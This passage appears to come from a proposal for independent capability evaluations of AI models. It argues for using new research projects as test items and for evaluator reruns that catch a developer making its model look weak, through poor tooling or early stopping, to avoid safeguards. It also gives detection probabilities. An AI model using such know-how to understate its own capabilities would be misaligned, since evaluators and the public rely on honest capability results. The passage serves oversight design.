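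Anthropic abandoned tests specified in advance partly because they became outdated. This specification fixes the rule but uses new projects each time, so the test changes with the company's research. If something unexpected makes the rule misleading, the company can depart from it, as *STREAM* also allows, provided it says so. The evaluator should then publish its own view of the departure, especially if the company is clearing a model that failed under the original rule.

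The company could easily train its model towards a fixed set of questions. Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing a test's procedures makes it more valid but publishing its items makes it less valid, and they recommend a protected supply of new items. New research projects are similarly protected, because nobody knows their results when the test begins. The company could still train its model on earlier projects of the same kind. But if that makes the model better at new research, the model has moved closer to the threshold and its higher score is correct.

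A company that wants to avoid safeguards is more likely to make the model look weak, for instance by giving it poor tools or stopping its work too early. The evaluator's reruns are meant to catch this. Suppose the company reports 15 successes and 45 failures, but the model would have succeeded on 10 of the failures with proper elicitation. If the evaluator reruns six of the failures at random, it has an 80% chance of picking at least one of those 10. If only three of the failures should have been successes, which is enough to change the verdict, the chance falls to 36%. Rerunning 12 failures would raise it to 62%.
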